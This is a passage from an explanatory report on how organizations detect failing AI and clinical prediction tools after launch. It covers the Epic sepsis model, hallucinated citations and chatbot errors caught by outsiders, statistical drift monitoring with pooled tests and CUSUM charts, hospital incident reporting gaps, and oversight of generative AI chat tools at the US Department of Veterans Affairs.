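News reports often misstated one of the findings. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, which is 7% of all 2,552 septic patients. Pew Charitable Trusts and others wrote that it had identified 7% of the patients whose treatment was late, but the actual share was about 21%. The model missed 1,709 septic patients, and Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of them received timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves roughly 680 whom the model missed and doctors treated late, so the model caught 183 of about 870 late-treated patients. It flagged nearly 7,000 hospitalizations to do so, about 38 for each of the 183.

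### Why the hospitals had not found out

Ward staff could see the model's many false alarms but had no way to see its other flaws. The University of Michigan explains that Epic had trained the model on billing codes and defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. To that doctor, a high score would have looked like a good prediction. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers who later studied the model suspect its data encoded clinicians' suspicions.

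A hospital could have found out by running the same kind of check as Michigan, but that would have taken data scientists and a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on billing records, and nobody required hospitals to do it. The FDA had not reviewed the model, and Pew Charitable Trusts points out that there was no formal system for monitoring its performance across sites and no central place to report failures. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic published its accuracy figures on a website for customers, so outside researchers could not easily compare them with results from elsewhere. Each of the 170 customers could easily have assumed that another had checked.

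Some hospitals may have checked the results and found them acceptable. MedCity News reported that Epic pointed to a preprint from University of Colorado Health in which Epic's model was more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score. Other hospitals may have found poor results and said nothing in public.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low alert level, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

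The alert level cannot explain the low area under the curve, which summarizes performance at every possible level. A higher level would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The point about tuning is harder to dismiss, because performance varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the model and reports an area under the curve of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis or cancer. Singh also accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under Epic's own definition of sepsis.

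A model that ranks patients poorly could still do some good if its alerts lead staff to check on more of them. Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* describes another research group that found the tool improved care. Epic cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

Epic then changed the model in ways that addressed much of the criticism. It adopted a more commonly accepted definition of sepsis onset and began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The second version came out in November 2022.

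The first large evaluation of the updated sepsis model across several health systems appeared more than three years later. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained the model on their own patients. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

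False alarms remained common. With the alert level set to catch 60% of septic patients, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. These results may also somewhat overstate how well the tool works, because the researchers followed Epic's guidance and left out septic patients who had no blood count in the first hour. At Michigan, that excluded almost a third of septic patients.

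Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the original study. Some may have had good reason to, because it performed reasonably well at the best of the four sites. But a hospital can't know whether it resembles that site until someone there checks.

### Errors found by customers, readers and courts

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on a system that penalizes welfare recipients. The department had agreed to pay the consultancy about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed references to works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor at the same university, and Rudge told the Associated Press that its title had sounded preposterous. The report also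 contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. Deloitte and the department had both missed the errors in review, although they could have found them by looking up each reference.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by a British Columbia tribunal, concerns a chatbot on the airline's website. In November 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travelers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after their flight. Another page of the website contradicted this. Moffatt discovered the error when Air Canada refused the refund, and about three months after the conversation an employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading. The tribunal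 found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. Customers who received the same answer but never claimed the fare would have had no reason to complain.

The case closest to piecemeal adoption is *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), from a court in California. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who worked it into a brief without knowing that it came from AI. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, found the arguments persuasive and looked up the decisions they relied on. Within weeks of the filing, he discovered that at least two did not exist and that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations, and Wilner ordered the firms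 to pay about $31,000.

Rudge, Moffatt and Wilner each had a reason to check, and a single instance, such as a book that doesn't exist, was enough to prove the error. Patients can't detect a rise in a sepsis score's miss rate, because each sees at most one score. Outsiders are therefore likely to find false statements and much less likely to find drift.

### Do outsiders notice most failures?

Outsiders appear to have caught most of the AI failures in published cases, but this could happen even if staff catch most failures overall. An organization that finds and repairs a fault has little reason to announce it, while court rulings and news stories are public. Suppose 100 tools fail, staff catch 80 of the failures and outsiders catch 20, and 5% of those caught by staff and half of those caught by outsiders become public. The public record would then contain 4 failures caught by staff and 10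 caught by outsiders, so outsiders would account for 71% of the known cases after catching only 20% of the failures.

Collections of incidents inherit this bias when they draw on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm from AI, reprints *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), from Becker's Hospital Review, in its entry on the Epic model.

In the Epic case, some insiders noticed problems earlier. STAT reported that some hospitals turned the alerts off, which implies that somebody there had judged them not worth having. When COVID-19 reached the United States, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had reduced their patient numbers by 35%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Finlayson and colleagues' *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021)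 reports that Michigan's own hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, more than a year before the study that made the model notorious. The public knows about this because people at research hospitals write papers. If a community hospital had deactivated the model, the only record would probably be in its own IT files.

The known cases show that some errors pass every internal check and reach the public, but we can't use them to estimate what share of failures outsiders find. An estimate would require several organizations to open their internal records of problems, including those that staff fixed the same afternoon, and to note who saw each one first.

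## Detecting a change in performance, team by team and pooled

A single team rarely has enough cases to notice that a tool's error rate has doubled. Pooled monitoring, which analyzes performance data from many teams or sites together, solves that problem if the tool has become worse everywhere, but it can hide a failure limited to one team or site for years.

### How many cases an analyst needs

Suppose twenty Eastmere departments use the same program to draft discharge letters. Every month, each department checks 40 randomly chosen letters against the patients' records and counts those with a serious error, such as a wrong drug dose. The error rate has long been 2%. Then the vendor changes the program, and the rate rises to 4%.

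The analyst has to decide how many errors should set off an alarm. A low threshold causes frequent false alarms, and a high one misses real failures. As a compromise, analysts commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of an alarm when the error rate has doubled. Statisticians call the 80% the power of the test.

Call the old rate p₀, the new rate p₁ and the number of checked letters n. If nothing has changed, the error rate among n letters varies around p₀ with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the analyst puts the threshold z_a = 1.645 standard deviations above p₀. If the rate has risen, the results vary around p₁ with a standard deviation of √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n), and 80% of them exceed the threshold if it lies z_b = 0.842 of these standard deviations below p₁. Both conditions hold when

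p₀ + z_a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = p₁ − z_b·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [z_a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_b·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This treats the results as normally distributed. NIST's *Sample sizes required* uses the same approximation, although the number of errors strictly follows a binomial distribution.

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% takes about 391 checked letters. In that many letters, an unchanged program would make about 8 errors and the faulty one about 16, and the alarm goes off at 13. One department needs almost ten months to check 391 letters. The twenty departments together check 800 a month, so they need about two weeks.

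The calculation assumes the old rate is known. A department that never measured that rate while the program was working has to estimate it, and will need more cases to detect a change.

Pooling also requires every team to count the same thing. If some departments count any wrong dose and others only dangerous ones, the combined rate has no clear meaning. If the departments had bought twenty different programs, their results could not be pooled, and each department would still need ten months to detect a change on its own.

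### When only one team is affected

Suppose the vendor's change is harmless, but one department adopts a new letter template that the program handles poorly. That department's error rate doubles to 4% while the other nineteen stay at 2%. The pooled rate rises from 2% to 2.1%, and detecting that takes about 123,000 letters, or nearly 13 years. It takes so many because n is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates.

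| Departments where the rate doubles | Pooled error rate | Letters needed | Time at 800 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 391 | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 3% | about 1,400 | just under 2 months |
| 5 | 2.5% | about 5,200 | 6.5 months |
| 1 | 2.1% | about 123,000 | nearly 13 years |

With four departments affected, the pooled analysis takes about ten months, which is no faster than one of them would be alone.

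Testing each department separately makes false alarms add up. If twenty departments each run a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in any month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the group would get about twelve a year. The tests would also often miss real changes. With 40 letters, the alarm threshold must be three errors to keep the false-alarm rate just under 5%, and a department whose error rate has doubled reaches that threshold in only about 21% of months.

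The analyst can make each test stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each department. A single department then needs about 780 letters to show a doubling, which takes more than a year and a half. This is slow, but much faster than 13 years. Larger failures show up sooner. If the new template raises one department's error rate from 2% to 10%, about 90 letters are enough even at the strict threshold, so the test should detect the failure in a little over two months. The pooled analysis would take about ten months.

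So it makes sense for Eastmere to run both analyses on the same data, with the 5% allowance for false alarms divided between them. The pooled analysis is good at finding small changes that affect everyone, such as a bad update, and the departmental one at finding large changes in one place. Both would miss a modest decline in one small department for a year or more. Adjusting the thresholds can't fix that, but checking more letters in each department would help.

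### Cumulative-sum charts

Tests on separate blocks of cases have a weakness. Two errors at the end of March and two at the beginning of April fall into different tests, and neither may look alarming. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running score that changes with every case. The method comes from manufacturing, and surgeons use it to follow their complication rates. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, set out the calculation for outcomes that either happen or don't. For the discharge letters, it would go like this:

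1. The analyst chooses the rate to treat as normal, 2%, and the rate worth catching, 4%.
2. A letter with an error adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the score. A letter without one adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021, which lowers the score slightly.
3. If the score would drop below zero, the analyst sets it to zero. Otherwise a long good spell would build up a credit, and a later run of errors would have to use it up before anyone noticed.
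4. If the score crosses a control limit, the chart signals a change and someone investigates.
5. The analyst then resets the score to zero and carries on.

Suppose the limit is 3. An error raises the score from zero to 0.69. Fifteen good letters bring it down to 0.38, and another error raises it to 1.08. It takes 34 good letters to cancel one error. At the old rate there are about 49 good letters for every error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate there are only 24, so the score tends to climb.

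The choice of limit involves the same trade-off as the alarm threshold did. Statisticians express it as the average run length, the mean number of cases before the chart signals. By a standard approximation, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about every 3,300 letters and detects a doubling after about 290. In one department, that is a false alarm every seven years and detection in about seven months. Twenty departmental charts would together give a false alarm about every four months. Raising the limit to 5 would reduce this to about one every three years, but a department would then need about 13 months to detect a doubling.

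A department should not set off alarms just because its cases are difficult, so a risk-adjusted chart accounts for each case's expected chance of an error. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of an error, an error adds 0.68 to the score if the case's expected chance was 1%, but only 0.43 if it was 30%. Cordier and colleagues built such charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon, using factors such as each patient's age, illnesses and type of operation.

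CUSUM suits the slow declines typical of drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends it for radiology data because methods that compare time windows tend to be worse at finding small, gradual shifts.

### Waiting for outcome labels

A reviewer can check a discharge letter on the day the program writes it, but can check a prediction only once its outcome label is available, and pooling does not shorten that wait. If the twenty departments used a model that predicts death within 180 days, with the same error rates as before, they would together make 391 predictions in two weeks. The analyst would need another six months for the last labels, so detection would take about six and a half months, compared with almost sixteen months for a single department.

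Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label a blind period. Banks have this problem with card fraud, because they often learn a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains days or weeks later.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how delayed labels affect detection. A model predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment, and a detector raises an alarm if the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began. When labels were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for this outcome, there was no alarm before the simulation ended. A longer simulation might have produced one, but only after the model had been making poor predictions for a long time.

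An analyst who doesn't want to wait for labels can monitor the inputs, which are available at once, but this detects only some kinds of drift. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a set of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free checks caught every change in the inputs. It never caught a change in the relation between inputs and fraud when the inputs stayed the same, and no method that uses only inputs could have. Fraudsters exploit this by making their transactions look like ordinary ones. In a hospital, new treatment guidelines can similarly change the relation between inputs and outcomes while the inputs stay the same.

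Another option is to make provisional labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system in which a language model reads radiologists' reports, extracts the diagnosis and compares it with the output of an imaging tool. Radiologists write these reports anyway, so the labels arrive quickly and from many sites, but the language model also makes mistakes. Suppose it gets 3% of the labels wrong, independently of the imaging tool. A real rise in the tool's error rate from 2% to 4% would then look like a rise from 4.9% to 6.8%, and detecting it would take about 900 cases instead of 391. If the true labels take six months, provisional labels are still worthwhile for twenty teams pooling their cases, but less so for a single team, which would need almost two years to collect enough.

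### Four hospital tools after launch

Kopanitsa followed four tools at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after launch to see which signals changed first: a patient deterioration score, a sepsis score, a diagnostic aid for outpatient clinics and a model that predicts poor outcomes from scans. Together the tools made about 1.8 million predictions. The organization did not retrain the models or change their alert thresholds in that time. Labels became available after one to three days for the deterioration score and two to eight weeks for the diagnostic aid.

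The study tracked both discrimination, which the area under the curve measures, and calibration, which is how well a model's predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

| Tool | Area under the curve: before launch, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before launch, first six months, later |
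|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis score | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic aid | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Imaging model | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis scores ranked patients almost as well as before, but their calibration was already clearly worse. An analyst who watched only the area under the curve would have seen little sign of a problem. If a ward acts whenever the predicted risk exceeds a fixed value, poor calibration can lead it to act on too many or too few patients even when the ranking is intact.

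Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail first, but the imaging model fits this pattern poorly. Its area under the curve fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, more than any other tool's, while its calibration slope ended closest to 1, so an organization would do better to track both measures.

Missing inputs and late data increased before or as calibration worsened. Kopanitsa measured how strongly each was associated with the calibration slope, on a standardized scale where zero means no association. The values ranged from −0.42 to −0.21 for missing inputs and from −0.35 to −0.08 for late data. For changes in patient demographics, they were close to zero, between −0.06 and −0.03. In the deterioration and sepsis scores, the missing items were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

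If this holds elsewhere, it helps small teams, because counting missing inputs requires no labels and can use every prediction. At Eastmere, for example, the laboratory update gave lactate results a new code. If 10% of sepsis scores normally lack a lactate value and all of them do after the weekend, a dozen patients are enough to make the fault obvious. But the analyst has to count the gaps before the program fills them with normal values, and may need the vendor's help to do so.

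The evidence for an early warning is weaker than the evidence for an association. A signal that rises at the same time as the failure is still better than waiting eight weeks for labels, but it gives no advance warning. The associations also don't prove that missing data caused the decline. All four tools come from one organization, and because the study doesn't name them, other hospitals can't tell whether they use the same ones. The study also excluded tools that the organization had retrained or adjusted, so the tools it included may have declined more than maintained tools do.

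### A cancer model during the pandemic

Since January 2019, cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania have used a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, the doctor gets a prompt to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 visits from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the model failed to flag 41.0% of the patients who died within 180 days. Between June and December 2020, it failed to flag 57.5%.

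The patients were similar in age and illness, and about as many of them died. But the share of visits with no laboratory results from the preceding months rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the model gave these visits an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for visits with results. Some patients without tests were probably healthier, but the model could also give a low score to a very sick patient who had not been tested. Toward the end of 2020 the scores began to return to normal, presumably because patients were resuming routine care.

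A "routine tech checkup" revealed the decline, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Parikh and colleagues describe the checkup as a retrospective analysis, and they posted the results in March 2022. The decline therefore went undetected for at most about two years, and the delay may have been much shorter. Anyone who relied on labels could hardly have detected it in less than six months, because a prediction from June 2020 couldn't be judged until December.

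The number of prompts would have given an earlier hint. The model flagged about 35% of visits before the pandemic and 28% afterwards. By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall of that size takes about 280 visits, and the clinics had more than 300 a day. It would actually have taken somewhat more, because the same patients came repeatedly. The fall would have been a reason to check the model, but not proof that it had got worse, since the sickest patients might have stopped coming.

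KFF Health News reported that the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, but that figure seems to be the fall in the share of visits flagged. The share of deaths the model missed rose by 16.5 points. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with patients who needed one. He also said that many institutions do not routinely monitor such tools.

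The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that the model's calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. An analyst at Penn who followed the advice to watch calibration might therefore have missed the problem. The model got worse at determining whether a patient crossed the 10% line, the decision doctors depended on, so a monitoring plan needs to include that decision as well as the general measures of quality.

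Counting flags doesn't reveal a decline in every tool. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm that ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. That group stays the same size however bad the ranking becomes. Detecting a decline requires comparing the rankings with outcomes, as Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) did in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of high-risk veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, partly because these outcomes had become less common. Among veterans who had neither outcome, the share ranked as high-risk (the false positive rate) rose from 8.5% to 8.8%.

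That small rise amounted to about 18,000 more false positives. Detecting it takes roughly 50,000 patients, so a clinic that followed 2,000 patients a year would need about 25 years. The national data include many times the required number of patients, but pooling could hide a clinic where the algorithm had become much worse. The data also may not be analyzed promptly. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023, almost two years after the last outcomes in the study.

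### Pooling without sharing patient records

The Veterans Health Administration can pool its data because it keeps a national database. Separate hospitals often can't share patient records, and departments in one group may store theirs in systems that don't work together. In federated monitoring, each site analyzes its own records and sends only summary figures to a central point. A simple error rate can be calculated this way without losing any information. If every Eastmere department reports how many letters it checked and how many had errors, the analyst gets the same totals as if they had read all the letters. The analyst can also use these reports to chart each department separately.

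*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of such a system at two hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers ran 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other through two commercial AI programs, as if the programs were in daily use. The images stayed at each trust, and a shared dashboard showed the combined signals an average of 20 seconds after an image entered the system. The system tracked whether the images looked unusual, how often the programs reported each finding, and how often human readers accepted the programs' results, none of which requires outcome labels.

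The image check flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust. Most of those had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient, that staff could correct before the problems affected the AI program's results.

Luis and colleagues monitored the programs' findings with CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, which signaled if the odds of a finding appeared to double or halve. Most findings stayed stable, but four produced a signal. One program, for example, began to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. Some or all of the signals may be false alarms, because each chart had a 5% chance of one and the researchers did not adjust for the number of charts. Two programs with 20 findings each, charted in both directions, would produce four signals on average even if nothing had changed.

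Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays apiece over three months. At the first trust, their agreement with the AI did not increase. At the second, a statistical model that pooled all four readers estimated that agreement rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. None of the four crossed the limit on their own chart, so pooling showed a trend that the separate charts could not confirm. The pooled average also hid one reader whose agreement with the AI was falling. The researchers didn't have the correct diagnoses, so they couldn't tell whether the other readers had learned to trust a good program or had stopped checking it.

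The trial shows that the system can run at two sites, but gives little evidence of how quickly the system would find a fault. The researchers didn't plant one, and the vendors didn't update their programs during the study. Some of the researchers also work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

The researchers never compared images and findings between the trusts, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the records they needed were gone by the time they extracted the second trust's data. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving. Small teams need longer retention even more, because a department that checks 40 cases a month needs at least ten months of results to detect a doubled error rate by itself.

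## Incident reports inside the organization

Statistical monitoring covers only the tools someone has set it up to track. Incident reports can cover anything that happens at work, so in principle they could expose a failure in a tool that no analyst monitors and that is missing from the inventory. They can also explain what happened to a particular patient, which a chart of error rates can't. But staff usually write these reports about a patient, and tracing the problem to a faulty program takes several more steps.

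### From a harmed patient to a faulty program

Suppose the program that drafts Eastmere's discharge letters starts leaving blood thinners off some medication lists. A family doctor relies on one of these letters and doesn't renew the prescription, and a month later the patient is back in the hospital with a blood clot. Five things have to happen before incident reports reveal the fault.

1. Someone recognizes the clot as harm from medical care and records it. Staff may see only bad luck in a patient who was prone to clots.
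2. Someone suspects the program. The letter has a doctor's signature on it, so it is natural to assume that the doctor forgot the drug.
3. The report names the program. If the form offers categories such as "medication error" and "delayed treatment", the person filling it in may pick one and never mention the software.
4. An investigator confirms from the patient's record that the program drafted the letter. By then the doctor may not remember which letters were drafts and which were typed from scratch.
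5. Someone connects the report with similar ones from other departments.

The numbers in the table are assumptions, except the one for the first step, which comes from a study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals had failed to record about half of the harm to patients.

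| Step | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital records the harm | 50% | HHS OIG, rounded in the hospitals' favor |
| Someone suspects the program | 30% | Assumption |
| The report names the program | 50% | Assumption |
| The record confirms that the program was used | 50% | Assumption |

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375, so about one harmed patient in 27 leads to a report that ties the harm to the program.

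The fifth step involves several reports. Suppose Eastmere's safety office needs two of them to see a pattern, and has a 50% chance of putting them together once they exist. If p is the chance that one harmed patient leads to a usable report, the chance of at least two such reports from 20 harmed patients is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

With p = 0.0375, that is about 17%. The chance that incident reports have revealed the fault after 20 patients have been harmed is half of this, or about 9%.

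The steps are not independent. A nurse who suspects the program will probably name it, which would make the true figure higher. But 30% may be much too high for the second step, because omissions are hard to notice. The calculation is a poor guide to how often reports work, but it is more useful for comparing ways to improve them.

### How much harm hospitals record

To measure what a reporting system misses, someone has to find the harm without using the system. HHS OIG does this by reviewing medical records. In the method Dorrill (2022) describes, nurses search each record for "triggers", clues that something went wrong. Doctors then review the full record, and a panel of doctors meets to reach a consensus.

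Reviewers found 299 harm events in a nationally representative sample of 770 patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) then asked the hospitals whether their own incident reports or other surveillance systems had captured each event. 154 hospitals replied in 2023 about 266 of the events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

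Hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the events, or 35%, and had missed 49%. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%, so the true capture rate was between about a third and a half. Hospitals were no more likely to have captured serious harm than temporary harm.

Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they were known complications or side effects. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that for 20% of the missed events, staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying disease. A further 16% (18% according to Fierce Healthcare) were events the hospital did not normally record. Staff said their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events.

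Harm from a faulty AI tool could easily fall into the first two groups. If the sepsis score misses a patient, the result looks like sepsis that got worse. The study may also overstate how well hospitals would capture the harm from Eastmere's letters, because it covered harm during hospital stays and a bad discharge letter causes harm after the patient leaves.

Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals caught 54% of the 94 events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. Neither method depends on a nurse deciding to fill in a form. But someone reviewing a record sees what happened to the patient and may find no trace of the software involved. Real-time monitoring can include automated alerts for conditions such as sepsis, so a hospital that relies on its sepsis score to flag patients in trouble would lose some of those flags when the score fails.

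Hospitals often recorded an event without investigating it. HHS OIG had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring. If the other captured events were similar, hospitals investigated perhaps one in eight of all harm events. Common reasons for not investigating were that the hospital thought the harm was unavoidable or had already found and fixed the cause. At Eastmere, a ward could decide that a doctor had forgotten the blood thinner, correct the letter and close the case, while the program kept leaving the drug out of other letters.

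The results look much better than those of a similar 2012 study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which estimated that incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) treats the fall in missed events from 86% to 49% as a sign of improvement. Part of the difference may come from the counting method, because the newer study also counted events that hospitals caught through record reviews and automated monitoring. Staff gave much the same main explanation in both studies. In the older one, 62% of all harm events went unreported because staff had not thought they were reportable, according to Health Data Management's *Survey*.

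All the events in the newer study date from October 2018, before hospitals had chatbots, and the hospitals answered questions about them roughly five years later. Their systems may have improved since. The study also didn't cover whether software had contributed to the harm, so it can't show how often hospitals get past the first step.

### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lacked several of the later steps. Its inspector general (VA OIG) began looking into generative AI in the VA health system in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an early warning, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and in June a full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

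VA lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in clinical information with an instruction, or prompt, and copy the answer into the patient's record. VA had no way to measure how many people did this. An online forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days, which suggests wide interest, though some of those users don't treat patients. Inspectors also found an app in which staff shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. Nobody at VA systematically tested the prompts or their output.

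VA was also trying out Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. VA classed the scribe as "high-impact", a category that the White House budget office defines for federal agencies. High-impact tools must meet requirements that include testing before launch, continued monitoring, training and human oversight. VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so none of these requirements applied to them, even though most of the clinical prompts in the app had a similar function to the scribe.

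VA's leaders chose the lighter treatment because they compared the chat tools to search engines and held that each user was responsible for checking the output. They also wanted staff to have access quickly, and considered some safeguards impractical. One leader told inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This was in line with a 2025 memorandum in which the budget office told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements.

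This position has some merit. A general chat tool has too many uses for anyone to test them all in advance, and staff who can't get an approved tool may turn to an unapproved one. The budget office's definition of high-impact AI covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and a draft that a doctor checks arguably doesn't qualify. For the same reason, VA OIG's inspectors judged that their own use of Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents was not high-impact.

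But the scribe's notes are drafts too, and VA had classed the scribe as high-impact. The comparison with a search engine is also weak because, as VA OIG points out, a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a record. The budget office also asked in its memorandum for risk management in proportion to the expected risk. VA would have been more consistent if it had classified each use, so that writing a clinical note had the same safeguards in any product.

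The leaders who introduced the chat tools at VA did not coordinate with its National Center for Patient Safety. The center's lead for AI told inspectors that "patient safety should be involved … even for awareness". The lead reported trying to contact the office responsible for digital health and meeting with it once, but no joint working group resulted.

VA staff report errors and near misses in a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. Inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The form had no category for AI, and the safety center couldn't add one on its own because VA shares the system with the Defense Health Agency, which is part of a different department. The center had asked the agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes but had not received a formal decision. The center's AI lead said that a safety manager might file an incident under what happened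 to the patient and never identify the AI tool's role, and that "we don't have the best answer yet."

VA also could not tell which records staff had written with AI. If the safety center had learned that a popular prompt tended to leave out drug allergies, it could not have found the notes that needed checking.

VA responded to the January warning before the full report came out. It gave the safety center a seat on a subcommittee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system in its next update and to teach staff to recognize and report incidents involving AI. In May 2026 the head of the health system agreed with two of the inspector general's three recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the third, which asked VA to define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools. The inspector general lists all three as open, with a target date of April 2027.

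The plan's new guidance is to include penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI, which could work against the rest of the plan. To report a serious error in a note that a chat tool wrote, a doctor may then have to admit to breaking a rule. VA could reduce this problem by promising not to punish people for what they disclose in a safety report.

### What zero reports can mean

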